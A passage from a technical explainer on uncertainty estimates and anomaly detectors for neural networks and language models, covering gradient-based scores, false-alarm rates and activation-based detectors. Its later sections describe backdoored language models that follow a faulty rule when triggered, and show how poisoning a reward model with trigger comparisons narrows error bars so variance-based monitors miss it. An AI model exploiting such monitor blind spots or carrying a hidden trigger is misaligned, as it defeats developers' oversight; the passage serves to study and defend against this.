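That objection is strong for scores based on averaged probabilities, because a small enough variance no longer affects them, but it is weaker for a threshold on the variance itself. Ten times as much data of the same kind reduces the variance of familiar inputs to about a tenth, while directions without data keep their prior variance. Inputs with unfamiliar features therefore stand out more if the developer resets the threshold.

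Another option is to train the network so that distances between features reflect differences between inputs. Gillis and Trappenberg review several such methods and rate three of them (DUQ, DUE and DDU) among the best for detecting unfamiliar inputs, with little extra computation. But these methods usually require changing the network or its training, so a developer can't simply add them to an existing language model.

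### What gradients from earlier layers add

Two inputs with the same final features can still have different derivatives with respect to earlier weights, as in the three-weight network.

*Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles* (Madras, Atwood and D'Amour, 2019) based an early anomaly score on this difference. The method finds the directions in weight space in which the training loss curves most, then removes those directions from the new input's gradient. The score is the length of the remaining gradient. A high score means that small weight changes could alter the prediction while barely affecting the training loss.

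In the three-weight network, the training loss curves only when v and w₁ change together. The familiar input's gradient, (2, 2, 0), lies entirely in that direction, so its score is zero. Removing that direction from the new input's gradient, (2, 0, 2), leaves (1, −1, 2), which has length 2.45.

The method needs no prior precision, but the developer has to decide how many directions to remove. Madras and colleagues used 3,000 for an image classifier. Storing that many directions for a language model with 7 billion weights would take 84 terabytes at four bytes per number.

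On four small datasets, the score's correlation with the disagreement among 20 separately trained networks was between 0.50 and 0.87. A harder test used photographs of faces. The researchers trained networks to predict one attribute, such as whether a person was labelled male, using only images in which that label matched a second attribute, such as wearing eyeglasses. They tested whether the score could detect images in which the two did not match. The table gives the network's error rate on those images, followed by the AUROC of each score.

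| Label and second attribute | Error rate | Ordinary confidence | Local ensembles (loss gradient) | Local ensembles (prediction gradient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male, eyeglasses | 98% | 0.738 | 0.770 | 0.364 |
| Male, hat | 96% | 0.677 | 0.684 | 0.544 |
| Attractive, eyeglasses | 90% | 0.461 | 0.454 | 0.519 |
| Attractive, hat | 93% | 0.433 | 0.456 | 0.582 |

The networks had mostly learned the second attribute instead of the label. For the first label, the gradient scores detected this at best slightly better than ordinary confidence did. For the second label, most scores were near chance. The better version of the gradient score also varied by task, so a developer would not know in advance which to use. These networks could be confidently wrong with little sign of it in the error bars, as could the reward head that learned length instead of quality.

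*Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Sharma, Azizan and Pavone, 2021) introduced SCOD, which is closer to a standard Laplace approximation. SCOD scores an input by the average change in the network's output probabilities, measured by KL divergence, when the weights vary according to the Laplace Gaussian. A formula gives this average without sampling. To save memory, SCOD makes one pass through the training data and keeps only an estimate of the directions with the most curvature. Leaving out the other directions can only raise the score, so this approximation is conservative.

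In tests on six tasks, SCOD often detected unfamiliar inputs as well as or better than an ensemble of five networks. On CIFAR-10, however, applying SCOD to all the layers worked worse than using the entropy of the network's ordinary predictions. Applying it to only the last 15% of the layers worked better. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the earliest layers detect patterns common to most natural images. But the later-layer version could also keep more directions, which may explain part of its advantage.

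Other studies disagree about whether earlier layers are needed. Gupta, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, studied networks that generate data by gradually removing noise. They found last-layer Laplace approximations insufficient for filtering out implausible generated time series, and used a random subset of all the weights instead. Wilson and colleagues conclude that linearizing only the last layer works about as well as linearizing all the weights.

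For large language models, developers often can't compute H properly because the original training data are unavailable. In *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) show that substitute data can distort the uncertainty estimates. They trained a small language model to classify newsgroup posts and computed H from posts on one topic at a time. Each time, the estimated uncertainty was too low for the topic that supplied the data.

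Their solution is to leave out the curvature and use the squared length of the gradient. They tested it on predicting whether a language model's answers were correct, not on flagging anomalous inputs. Combined with an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, it had an AUROC of 0.63 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It was near chance on the factual questions of TriviaQA.

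An anomaly score that leaves out the curvature no longer compares the input with the training data. In the three-weight network, the gradients for the familiar and new inputs both have a squared length of 8, so both inputs get the same score. A developer who fine-tunes a model does have the fine-tuning data, and can use it to compute H for the adapter weights. The score then flags inputs unlike the fine-tuning data, including many that the original model handles well.

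### Rare anomalies and false alarms

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when anomalies are rare. Suppose 1 input in 10,000 is anomalous, and the detector flags 90% of anomalous inputs and 5% of normal ones. Out of a million inputs, it would flag 90 of the 100 anomalies and 49,995 of the 999,900 normal inputs. Only about 0.2% of the flagged inputs would be anomalous, so reviewers would have to examine about 556 for every anomaly they find.

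The AUROC doesn't reflect this problem. If the scores of normal and anomalous inputs follow Gaussians with the same spread, this detector has an AUROC of 0.98. The AUROC compares one random anomaly with one random normal input, so it doesn't depend on how rare anomalies are. It also averages the detection rate over all false-alarm rates, including many too high for any operator to accept.

The operator can raise the threshold until the detector flags only 0.01% of normal inputs. It then raises about 100 false alarms in a million inputs, but finds only about 21 of the 100 anomalies. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the missed anomalies could do.

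An evaluator should report the share of anomalies detected at a false-alarm rate that reviewers can handle, and the share of flags that would be correct at the expected frequency of anomalies. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 0.01% takes far more than 10,000 normal inputs, because a detector with that rate would flag only one in 10,000 on average.

Li and colleagues tested detectors that flag anomalous inputs using a classifier's ordinary confidence. With thresholds that flagged 5% of normal ImageNet images, the detectors missed more than 60% of anomalous images on average. The researchers also tested BART, a language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At the same false-alarm rate, the detectors missed more than 95% of the examples from one unfamiliar dataset and more than 92% from another, compared with the 95% that random flagging would have missed.

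A second detector could check the inputs that the first one flags. If it had the same error rates and made independent mistakes, 81 anomalies and about 2,500 normal inputs would still be flagged, so about 3% of the flags would be correct. In practice, detectors often make similar mistakes.

### Detectors built on activations

Activations are the intermediate values a network computes as it processes an input. A developer can record them at any layer without computing gradients. Some detectors use them to look for outputs that a model produced for unusual internal reasons, an approach called mechanistic anomaly detection.

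Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name from another. They fitted anomaly detectors only to easy questions with names from the first group, then tested whether the detectors could identify the faulty rule on harder questions with new names from both groups.

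The Mahalanobis distance on activations had an average AUROC of 0.816 for Mistral and 0.741 for Llama. The results varied widely by task. The best detectors were nearly perfect on arithmetic for both models, but most detectors were close to chance for Llama on questions about city populations. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful where the stakes are low, but that no detector worked for every model and task.

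They also tried attribution patching, which estimates how changes to the activations would affect the output. Like linearized error bars, it uses a first-order approximation, but in the activations instead of the weights. With the Mahalanobis distance, it scored 0.827 for Mistral and 0.639 for Llama. It sometimes did modestly better than chance where activations alone did not, but simply combining the two gave no improvement. Detectors that used activations performed very similarly across tasks and layers, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99.

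The most useful layer can also differ between models. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger in the input sets off. Signs of a backdoor appeared in the middle layers of Llama-3 but in the late layers of Gemma-2. The method therefore measures how the activations change from each layer to the next and combines the results across all layers. A variance computed only from last-layer features could miss a signal that fades before that layer.

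### Familiar inputs that lead to bad behaviour

Activation detectors and linearized variances can also measure different things. A linearized variance shows whether an input differs from the data that determined the weights, but not whether the model behaves well on familiar inputs.

In the experiment by Johnston and colleagues, the fine-tuning data contained both groups of names. If a developer computed H from all of that data, prompts that triggered the faulty rule would look as familiar as the others. The activation detectors had a chance of distinguishing them only because the researchers fitted the detectors to trusted examples alone.

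A backdoor can make an error bar narrower. Suppose an attacker adds 500 comparisons to a reward model's training data, all favouring responses that contain a trigger phrase. With a prior precision of 1 and full weight for each comparison, the trigger feature has a standard deviation of 0.045, less than half that of the ordinary feature with 99 comparisons. Because the model's uncertainty about the trigger feature is so low, a flag based on variance would pass the responses that exploit it.

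A developer could instead compute H from trusted examples only. The score would no longer be an error bar for the trained weights, but it could flag inputs whose gradients differ from those of the trusted examples. To see whether gradients are worth the extra computation, the developer could compare this score with the Mahalanobis distance on activations, fitting both to the same trusted data. The developer should test both scores on a subject that was absent from training and a trigger that was present in it, and measure the detection rate for each at a fixed false-alarm rate, such as 0.1%. A gradient score that detects the new subject but misses the trigger would still be useful for finding unfamiliar inputs, but not backdoors.
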